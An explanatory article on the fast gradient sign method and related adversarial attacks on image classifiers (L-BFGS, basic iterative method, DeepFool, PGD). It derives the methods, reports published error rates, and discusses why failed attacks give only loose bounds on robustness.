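# The Fast Gradient Sign Method: cheap adversarial examples and what they miss

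## What an attack on a classifier tries to do, and what its failure shows

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies them. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published it in 2014. It computes one gradient per image and then changes every pixel value by the same small amount, so it can produce adversarial examples in very large numbers. But it tries only one altered version of each image, and a slower search often finds a more damaging one. Researchers have used FGSM to attack, test and train models. How far to trust the results depends on what an attack searches for and what we can conclude when the search fails.

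### The classifier, its loss and the unit of cost

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. These models receive an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The model computes a raw score (a logit) for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The model then labels the image with the most probable class. The experiments often use three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, ten classes), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes).

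A loss function, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an image x whose true label is y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. In training, an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient with respect to the image, which has one entry for each pixel value. The sign of an entry shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss, and its size shows how steeply. The gradient is a reliable guide only near the image where the attacker computed it.

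Computing that gradient takes one forward pass, which runs the image through the model to obtain the loss, and one backward pass, which works back through the layers to obtain all the gradient's entries at once. The two passes together are a convenient unit of computation. FGSM takes one unit per image. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack that takes many small steps inside the allowed region, takes one unit per step for each restart. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, note that the standing advice is to run at least 1,000 steps, and they equate one such test on ImageNet with 100 full rounds of training. Counting steps can mislead because some implementations run two backward passes per step, so Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of 102 attack implementations, counted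 passes instead and stopped every attack at 2,000 passes, or 1,000 units.

### What the attacker may do

An attack means little without a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace the whole image.

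An attack may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless.

A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker can't but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, acknowledges that white-box access is a very strong assumption, but makes it to test systems against the worst case. A model that withstands every white-box attack within some limit also withstands every black-box attack within that limit, but a model that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against white-box ones.

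An attacker's capability here means how much they may change the input. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three common measures of this change. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ.

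A change can be small by one of these measures and large by another. In a greyscale MNIST image of 28 by 28 pixels, turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on all three. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1, which a person would see as faint speckle or haze, gives an L∞ distance of 0.1, but an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L0 distance of 784. L∞ suits FGSM, which spreads a tiny change over the whole image.

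The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the threat model allows to any single value. Typical budgets are 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. All inputs within the budget make up the perturbation ball around the original, which under the L∞ measure is a cube with sides of length 2ε. For an MNIST image, the cube has 784 dimensions and 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, a 237-digit number and far too many to try one by one.

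The ball is an imperfect stand-in for the set of changes that leave the true label unchanged. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited and a poor match for many real attackers, who can rotate an image or stick something on an object. They defend it because a model that fails inside so small a region will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

### The worst case, and training against it

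With the budget fixed, the attacker's problem is to find the perturbation δ that does the most harm:

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

FGSM tries to maximise the loss within the ball of allowed perturbations in one step, and PGD tries to do so in many. Neither is guaranteed to find the maximum, because a neural network's loss has many local maxima within the ball, and a method that follows the local gradient may stop at a low one.

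An attack can raise the loss a good deal without changing the predicted label. In a ten-class problem, a loss below 0.69 means that the true class has more than half the probability, so the label must be right. A loss above 2.30 means that the true class has less than a tenth, so another class must have a higher probability and the label is wrong. Between those values, the label can be right or wrong.

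Some attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's optimisation-based attack, look for the smallest δ that produces an error. They return a distance for each image rather than success or failure at one fixed budget.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's maximisation inside the trainer's minimisation:

min over θ of E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

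Here E stands for the average over images and labels from the data. This is the min–max objective of adversarial training. The inner part is an attack, and the outer part is ordinary training on the worst version of each image instead of the original. If the inner maximum is close to zero for every image, no permitted perturbation can fool the model. This holds only for the true maximum, though, and a training run has only the point its attack found. If a much worse point lies elsewhere in the ball, the model can reduce the measured loss without becoming robust.

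### Why a failed attack proves little

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, as Doldo and colleagues define it, is the share that the model classifies correctly both unaltered and under every perturbation in the ball. A single perturbation that causes a misclassification disqualifies an image, and running the model once on the perturbed image is enough to confirm it. Showing that no such perturbation exists requires ruling out every point in the ball.

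Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack does far better because it directs the search, but it can still miss failures. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *New CleverHans Feature*, a short report on a software library of attacks, that a successful attack shows the model is vulnerable on that input, while a failed one leaves the tester unsure whether a different attack would have worked. Accuracy under a given attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

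Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly. A weak attack fools it on three of them, and a strong attack with the same budget fools it on seven.

| Attack | Images on which the model errs | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2, 5, 9 | 70% |
| Strong | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 30% |
| Either one, image by image | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 20% |

The model is the same in all three rows. A tester with only the weak attack would report 70% robust accuracy, and each individual result would be correct. The weak attack also succeeds on image 9, where the strong one fails. Because of such cases, Goodfellow recommends combining the attacks' results for each image before averaging. In his extreme example, there are 100 images and 100 attacks, and each attack fools the model on just one image, a different one each time. The best single attack gives a 1% error rate, but the true rate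 is 100%. No attack in the table succeeds on images 4 and 7, so true robust accuracy could be 20%, 10% or zero.

For small networks, it is possible to determine whether an adversarial example exists when an attack fails to find one. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) rewrote a network as a set of linear constraints plus yes-or-no variables, one for each unit that a perturbation might switch on or off. Given enough time, a solver then returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. On an MNIST network trained to be robust, the error rate was 26.13% on clean images and 39.22% under PGD, a strong attack, with a perturbation budget of 0.4. The exact error rate for that budget was 48.98%, so PGD had missed an adversarial example for nearly one test image in ten.

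With a budget of 0.1, on a network of the same design, the two figures were much closer, at 4.11% and 4.38%. PGD tended to miss when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the limit of the budget. So a strong attack's failure provides some information, though how much depends on the model and the budget. The exact method took about ten hours on eight processors for a test set of small digits, and Carlini and colleagues say exact checking is often infeasible even for networks of modest size. For most models, only an upper bound from attacks is available.

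The bound can be very loose when a defence happens to obstruct the attack used to test it. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss that a particular attack reaches "obscurity". They retested published defences with stronger attacks, including one that estimates slopes from trial perturbations instead of using the model's own gradients. PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10, fell from 75% accuracy to under 10%, while a model that Mądry's group had adversarially trained with PGD started at 47% and barely dropped. The original scores therefore ranked the two defences in the wrong order. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports that every established attack in its comparison had at least one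 case where its figure for robust accuracy was at least 50.4% higher than the figure from the paper's own attack.

When an attack fails, a tester can at least check whether the failure is any evidence of robustness. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying the defended model so that it certainly has adversarial examples, then running the same attack again. If the attack also fails on the modified model, its failure on the original model is no evidence of robustness.

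### What makes one adversarial example better than another

The simplest measure is the success rate at a fixed budget, which is three in ten versus seven in ten in the table above. It is easy to report, but it depends on the budget and counts a narrow error the same as a confident one.

Another way to judge an attack is to compare the loss it reaches with the maximum loss in the perturbation ball. This matters most for adversarial training, where the min–max objective requires the point with the highest loss, not just any misclassified point. The true maximum is usually unknown, so researchers use the highest loss found by a long search from many starting points.

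Attacks can also be ranked by how close their adversarial examples are to the original images, and FGSM ranks poorly by design. It changes every pixel whose gradient is not exactly zero by the full perturbation budget, even when a tenth of that budget would have changed the label. Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the closest adversarial example. Cinà and colleagues measured how far it falls short. They reran FGSM at a series of budgets to find the smallest that worked for each image, then scored every attack against a hypothetical one that always achieves the smallest perturbation found by any method. On their CIFAR-10 models, FGSM fooled the model on 97.6% of images when the budget could grow without limit, compared with 100% for APGD, an iterative attack that adapts its step size. For closeness to the smallest known perturbations, FGSM scored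 62.9 out of 100 and APGD scored 97.5. FGSM used 20 backward passes per image, one for each rerun, and APGD used 755.

Coverage, the share of damaging inputs in the ball that an attack can reach, is the hardest of these qualities to measure. For a fixed model, image and budget, FGSM returns the same point every time it runs, whereas PGD can start from random points and finish at different ones. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times around the same image and found peaks that lay far apart in the ball but had very similar losses. An attack could therefore come close to the maximum loss on every image and still leave most of the damaging region unexplored. Exact verification doesn't solve this problem, because it can prove that a damaging input exists without showing how many others there are.

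## 2013–2014: from slow optimisation to a single gradient step

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made an image classifier give a wrong label of their choice by changing the image so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. Their attack ran a separate, slow optimisation for every image. FGSM, which replaced it a year later, caused errors on most test images by computing only one gradient per image.

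### The L-BFGS attack

Given an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest perturbation r that makes the model output l:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r lying between 0 and 1

Here f(x) is the label the model gives to x. The condition f(x + r) = l is awkward for an optimiser, because a label either changes or doesn't, and nothing in between shows which way to go. They therefore replaced it with a penalty:

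minimise c‖r‖ + L(θ, x + r, l), with every value of x + r lying between 0 and 1

The loss is now the loss for the wrong label, so reducing it pushes the model towards l. The constant c controls how heavily the attack penalises distance. If c is too large, the optimiser barely moves the image and the label doesn't change, but if c is too small, the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attack solves the problem repeatedly with different values of c to find the closest image that gets the label l. Carlini and Wagner mention bisection as one way to search, which repeatedly tries the value halfway between one that works and one that doesn't.

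Each of those solutions takes many steps. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves, and it needs at least one new gradient per step. The work per image is therefore the number of values of c multiplied by the number of steps for each. The penalty method would give an exact answer if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss isn't, so the answer is only approximate.

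The attack worked on every image the researchers tried. On AlexNet, a large ImageNet classifier, the average distortion (the root-mean-square change per pixel) over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. On two small MNIST networks, average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 reduced accuracy on the training images from 100% to zero. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger change, caused no errors on either network, and a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on only about 5% of images. With a standard deviation of 1, the digits were hardly readable, but a model still classified 51% of them correctly.

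Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for this. They suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability, scattered through the space of images like rational numbers among the reals. A random sample would almost never land in a pocket, but every image would have one nearby.

They also tried training on adversarial examples, mixing a pool of them into the training set and continually replacing part of the pool with new ones. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with only weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers.

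L-BFGS was too slow for adversarial training to be practical at scale. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed L-BFGS and FGSM on a 2015 laptop. For a small convolutional MNIST network, L-BFGS took more than 4 seconds per example and FGSM took 20 milliseconds. For a larger CIFAR-10 network, the times were more than 50 seconds and 180 milliseconds. At the MNIST speeds, attacking each of the 60,000 training images once would take at least 67 hours with L-BFGS and 20 minutes with FGSM. Adversarial training needs new examples on every pass because the network's parameters have changed since the old ones were made.

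FGSM was faster, but its perturbations in the same comparison were three to five times as large as those from L-BFGS. However, the comparison measured size by L2 distance, which L-BFGS minimises and FGSM does not.

### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave up the search for the smallest perturbation. They fixed the budget ε and treated the loss as if it were a linear function of the pixels. Writing g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image,

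L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ, where g·δ = Σ gᵢδᵢ

The L∞ budget restricts each δᵢ separately to the range from −ε to ε, so each term of the sum can be maximised on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. If it is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|, and together these choices give

δ = ε · sign(g), with a predicted gain in loss of ε Σ|gᵢ|

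Even pixels with tiny gradient entries move by the full ε, because an L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel separately. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) also derive the best step under other limits. Under an L2 limit, for example, the best step points along the gradient itself, so pixels with larger entries move further. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the target label and subtracts ε times its sign from the image.

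### The error in the linear estimate

A fuller expansion of the loss has a second-order term:

L(θ, x + δ, y) = L(θ, x, y) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the pixels change. FGSM ignores the second-order term and everything after it. With δ = ε · sign(g), the predicted gain from the linear term grows in proportion to ε, but the second-order correction grows in proportion to ε².

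Suppose the absolute values of the gradient entries add up to 10, and the loss curves downwards along the FGSM direction so that a step of size ε raises it by 10ε − 40ε². With a budget of 0.05, FGSM's linear approximation predicts a gain of 0.5, and the actual gain is 0.4. With a budget of 0.25, it predicts 2.5, but the actual gain is zero because the loss peaks at a step of 0.125 and then falls back. The neglected quadratic term matters most when the budget is large, the gradient is small or the loss curves sharply along the chosen direction.

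Second derivatives don't fully describe how the gradient changes in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The scores of such a network are exactly linear inside each of many small regions, and the gradient jumps at the borders between them. The error in FGSM's predicted gain is at most ε times the largest change in the gradient along the path from x to x + δ, measured by summing the absolute changes of its entries. This bound covers both jumps and smooth curvature. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar bound for a step along the gradient itself. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses the gap between the true loss and its linear estimate to measure how linear a model is around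 an image.

For logistic regression, which separates two classes with one linear score, FGSM finds the worst point in the perturbation ball exactly. Let the score be s = w·x + b and the label y be +1 or −1. The loss, log(1 + exp(−ys)), is curved but always rises as ys falls, so the attacker only has to make ys as low as possible. Because ys is linear in the pixels, the best perturbation is −εy · sign(w), which lowers ys by ε Σ|wᵢ|. FGSM returns this perturbation, even though its linear estimate may misjudge how much the loss rises.

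This guarantee doesn't extend to ten classes, even if every score is linear. The attacker can target any of the nine other classes, and each has its own best perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues note that one perturbation usually can't align with all the classes' weights at once.

### Why random noise does so little

A logistic regression model for MNIST images has 784 inputs, one for each pixel. If every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, changing one pixel by ε = 0.25 shifts the score by only 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. FGSM chooses the sign of each pixel's change so that all 784 shifts go in the same direction, which moves the score by 9.8.

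Random noise that adds or subtracts 0.25 at each pixel changes every pixel by as much as FGSM does, but its effects on the score mostly cancel. The total shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35, which is 28 times smaller than FGSM's shift. If the model starts with a score of 4, it gives the right class a probability of 98.2%. Noise one standard deviation in the harmful direction reduces that to 97.5%, while FGSM reduces it to 0.3%.

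Goodfellow and colleagues argued that sums like this are enough to explain adversarial examples. If the average weight has size m and there are n inputs, the score can shift by εmn, which grows with n while the change to each pixel stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the growth rate to √n, because designers normally set a network's initial weights in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit. With four times as many pixels, the weights in the example would be half as large, so the shift would double to 19.6 instead of quadrupling.

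### Error rates in the 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues first attacked a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25. They justified such a large perturbation by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

They then attacked softmax regression, which is the ten-class version of logistic regression; a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions; and an RBF network, whose units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored point.

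| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

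The CIFAR-10 budget isn't comparable with the 8/255 that later became standard, because the researchers had rescaled the images. On ImageNet they used a budget of 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. That was enough to make GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls the image famous.

Several entries in the table tested rival explanations. Averaging twelve networks did not remove adversarial examples, although it should have if they came from the quirks of individual networks. Using a model that learns what digits look like as well as how to label them did not help either. The RBF network also made many errors, but with almost no confidence in them.

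FGSM suits softmax regression better than a maxout network. The maxout network's gradient changes across the input space, so a single step may miss more adversarial examples. The table therefore shouldn't be read as a ranking of robustness.

### Training on FGSM examples

With an attack this cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new adversarial examples throughout training. They minimised an equal mixture of two losses:

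½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y)

Goodfellow and his colleagues recomputed the gradient from the current parameters, so the adversarial examples changed as the model trained. They first aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training reduced the clean error of a maxout network with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. The clean error averaged 0.782% across five runs, compared with 1.14% for the same large network without adversarial training. No published model that ignored the layout of the pixels had a lower error, but the difference from a rival's 0.79% was not statistically significant.

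Error under FGSM fell much further, from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Training with random noise gave little or no protection. A network trained with ε added to or subtracted from each pixel at random had an error of 86.2% under FGSM, and one trained with noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε had an error of 90.4%. Penalising the sum of absolute weights in the first layer also failed, because the penalty was either too strong for the network to fit the training data or too weak to reduce clean error.

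The 17.9% figure was measured on single-step examples, the same kind the network had trained on, and it underestimates the worst case. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave the trained network FGSM examples made on the original network, it misclassified 19.6% of them. A white-box attack should do at least as well as that, but FGSM did slightly worse with the trained network's own gradients, so it was missing adversarial examples within the budget. As Bubeck and colleagues recount, Mądry's group later showed that models trained on single-step examples remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Other researchers found a small amount of label leaking in the 2014 MNIST model, meaning that the perturbation itself helped the model identify the correct class.

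"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports a limitation of its training method. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, so gradient descent can't account for how the attack will change when the parameters change. Smoother perturbations avoided this problem but improved clean accuracy less.

### Broad regions or scattered pockets?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples should fill broad, connected regions rather than scattered pockets, because the direction of a perturbation matters most. In their explanation, any large enough perturbation that has a positive dot product with the gradient will produce an adversarial example.

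Their direct evidence came from one image of a 4 and one ordinarily trained maxout network. They moved the image forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction and plotted the ten class scores as ε changed. The scores followed nearly straight lines with a few bends, and once the predicted label became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. If the adversarial examples had been isolated points, the prediction should have switched back and forth between right and wrong.

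This rules out fine pockets along that line, but the image has 783 other dimensions, and the plot would look the same if the region were extremely thin in those. Part of the range was also far beyond any reasonable perturbation size, where the inputs no longer resembled digits. The experiment didn't try other directions within the perturbation ball, so it couldn't show how wide the region was or whether there were separate regions elsewhere. Researchers began to measure that in 2017.

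In the logistic regression example, the adversarial region is broad but almost impossible to hit at random. Starting from a score of 4, FGSM's perturbation overshoots the boundary by 5.8, and reversing the change to any one pixel moves the score back by only 0.025. An attacker could therefore reverse up to 231 of the 784 changes and still fool the model. A random choice of signs would have to match FGSM's on at least 553 pixels, which is more than 11 standard deviations above the average of 392. Szegedy's finding that random noise fails is therefore compatible with Goodfellow's finding that adversarial regions are broad. The condition that the perturbation be "large enough" also matters. A random perturbation one standard deviation in the harmful direction needs a budget of about 2.9 to change the label, nearly three times the full range from black to white, whereas FGSM needs just over 0.1.

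### Are neural networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued more broadly in the 2014 paper that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Part of their evidence was agreement between models. When a maxout network and a softmax regression model both misclassified an image made to fool the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. They took this agreement as a sign that different networks learn something close to the same linear classifier.

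They also fed the models random noise, expecting a linear model to grow more confident the further an input lies from its training data. A maxout network gave some digit a probability above 50% on 98.35% of the noise images, and an RBF network did so on none. The figure for softmax regression, the most linear of the three, was 59.8%, so linearity alone doesn't explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, a single gradient step from random noise towards a chosen class succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks.

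Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the argument from dimension on the grounds that adding inputs increases the shift an attacker can cause, but can also increase the score the attacker has to overcome. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling either classifier on 99% of digits took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel, though the larger images had 51 times as many inputs. They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. In each image the left half was noise and the right half was either black or white. The only way to change the label was to turn the right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes.

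Whether a linear model is vulnerable therefore depends on whether its clean score grows as fast as the attacker's shift when the number of inputs increases. The score did so for Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, because the new pixels mostly repeated what the old ones showed, but it doesn't in a network with random weights. Bubeck and colleagues prove that in a two-layer network of that kind, with d inputs, the score and the length of the gradient both stay around 1 while the length of the image is √d. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, so a single step of length around 1 is enough to reverse the classification. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to other types of unit. These proofs cover untrained networks and use a step along the gradient rather than its sign.

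Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption directly on trained networks. They computed every point at which a network switches from one linear piece to another on the line between an image and its FGSM example. If the network were linear over that distance, there would be no such points, but the lines crossed many pieces. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the median FGSM line crossed pieces 1.36 times as densely as a random line of the same length. The pieces might still have had similar slopes, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line and found an average difference above 250%.

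That is strong evidence against the literal claim that an image and its FGSM example lie on the same linear piece, but it doesn't explain why FGSM works so often. The loss rises as long as the gradient along the path has a positive dot product with the step on average, even if the gradient changes a great deal along the way. FGSM's high success rates are therefore weaker evidence of linearity than Goodfellow and colleagues thought.

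Robustly trained networks are more linear than ordinary ones, which is a further problem for the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces in them over the same distance. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports an error in local linearity about 100 times lower for robustly trained ImageNet models than for a normally trained one, although a flatter loss would also reduce that measure. Gradient size seems to explain vulnerability better than linearity does. FGSM's predicted gain is ε Σ|gᵢ|, so an attacker gains little from a perfectly linear loss if its gradient is small. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, a network's average gradient size closely tracked its vulnerability.

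## 2015–2016: attacks that spend more computation on each example

FGSM uses a single gradient, which may no longer apply where its step ends. Three attacks from 2015 and 2016 recompute the gradient as the image changes: the basic iterative method, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. They compute between about ten and 200,000 gradients per example.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has two pixels, the attacker may change each by at most 1, and the loss, measured from its starting value of 0, is

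δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ − 2δ₁δ₂

The gradient is (1 − 2δ₂, 0.2 − 2δ₁), which at the original image is (1, 0.2). Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels by 1. Its linear estimate predicts a gain of 1.2, but the loss at (1, 1) is −0.8, so the attack has improved the model's answer. Raising either pixel alone would have increased the loss, but the term −2δ₁δ₂ lowers it when both are raised. FGSM misses this because the term contributes nothing to the gradient at the original image.

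An attacker who takes sign steps of 0.25 and recomputes the gradient each time does much better:

| Step | (δ₁, δ₂) | Loss | Gradient at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.2) |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.175 | (0.5, −0.3) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (1, −0.8) |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.25) | 1.075 | (1.5, −1.3) |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 1.9 | (2, −1.8) |
| 5 | (1, −0.75) | 2.35 | (2.5, −1.8) |
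| 6 | (1, −1) | 2.8 | (3, −1.8) |

The first step moves in the same direction as FGSM. After that step, the second entry of the gradient is negative, so the attack reverses direction on the second pixel. From step 4 onwards, the first pixel is at its limit, so only the second one changes. The loss of 2.8 is the highest in the square.

A smaller budget reduces FGSM's shortfall but doesn't eliminate it. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, FGSM would raise the loss by 0.18, while the best corner, (0.3, −0.3), would raise it by 0.42.

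Small steps don't guarantee the maximum either. From (−0.5, 0.8), the same procedure climbs to (−1, 1) and stops there with a loss of 1.2, because both entries of the gradient push the pixels against their limits. Later attacks therefore start from several random points.

### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned this procedure into an attack on real networks. Starting from the original image, the basic iterative method repeats

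xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(gₙ))

where gₙ is the gradient of the loss at the current image xₙ and α is the step size. The clip function moves any pixel that has left the perturbation ball, or the valid range of brightness, back to the nearest permitted value.

On the usual scale of 0 to 255, they set α to 1 and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. A budget of 8 therefore takes ten steps, each with its own gradient, and a budget of 16 takes 20. They chose this rule so that a pixel could reach the edge of the ball while the computation stayed manageable, but it leaves few steps for changes of direction. With a budget of 8, a pixel can take one step the wrong way and still reach the opposite edge, but not two. In the two-pixel example, where the budget is four steps wide, the attack would take five steps under this rule and stop at (1, −0.75).

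Kurakin and his co-authors also tried a targeted version, which takes steps that make the model's least likely class more probable. They did this because ImageNet has many nearly identical classes, and they didn't find it very interesting for a model to mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" tested FGSM and two iterative attacks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a standard classifier. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budget, 2 out of 255. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to a budget of 32 and approached zero only near 128, where FGSM's changes had made the images unrecognisable to people as well. The basic iterative method did better than FGSM for budgets below 48, and the least-likely-class version fooled the model on most images even with a small budget.

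They then printed some of the images, photographed the printouts with a phone and classified the photographs. The results for a budget of 16, with 102 randomly chosen images per attack, were:

| Attack | Accuracy on the digital images | Accuracy on the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Least-likely-class version | 1.0% | 60.0% |

With samples this small, the eight-point gap between FGSM and the basic iterative method could be chance. The least-likely-class version does far better than both on the digital images, although it takes the same number of steps as the basic method. So the choice of what to maximise mattered more here than the number of steps.

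The order is reversed on the photographs. Photographing the images undid 12.5% of FGSM's successes and 72.2% of the least-likely-class version's. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. Blurring, noise and JPEG compression had a similar effect, undoing up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks' successes. An iterative attack is therefore the stronger test of a model that receives the exact pixel values, but FGSM's cruder perturbation can do more harm when something alters the image before it reaches the model.

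### DeepFool

FGSM and the basic iterative method both need a preset limit on the size of the perturbation. DeepFool instead looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the predicted label to any other class.

With two classes and a linear score s = w·x + b, the model changes its answer where s = 0. The shortest way there is straight along w:

δ = −(s / ‖w‖²) w, with length |s| / ‖w‖

In the earlier logistic regression example, with 784 weights of ±0.05 and a starting score of 4, this formula changes each pixel by 0.102. FGSM with ε = 0.25 changed each pixel by more than twice the necessary amount.

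A network's boundaries are curved and there is one for each rival class, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues treat the network as linear around the current image, move to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and start again from the new point:

1. For every rival class k, compute the gap between its score and the score of the original class, and the gradient wₖ of that gap with respect to the image.
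2. Divide the size of each gap by ‖wₖ‖ to estimate the distance to that class's boundary, and choose the class with the shortest distance.
3. Move the image along wₖ by that distance.
4. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise go back to the first step.

At the end, the attack multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to push the image just over the boundary. The procedure is greedy because it always moves toward whichever boundary looks closest at the time, so it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

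Each round needs one gradient per class. DeepFool typically took fewer than three rounds, so a ten-class problem needs at most about 30 gradients. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a single round could need 1,000. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes the number of classes to test and the maximum number of rounds as user settings.

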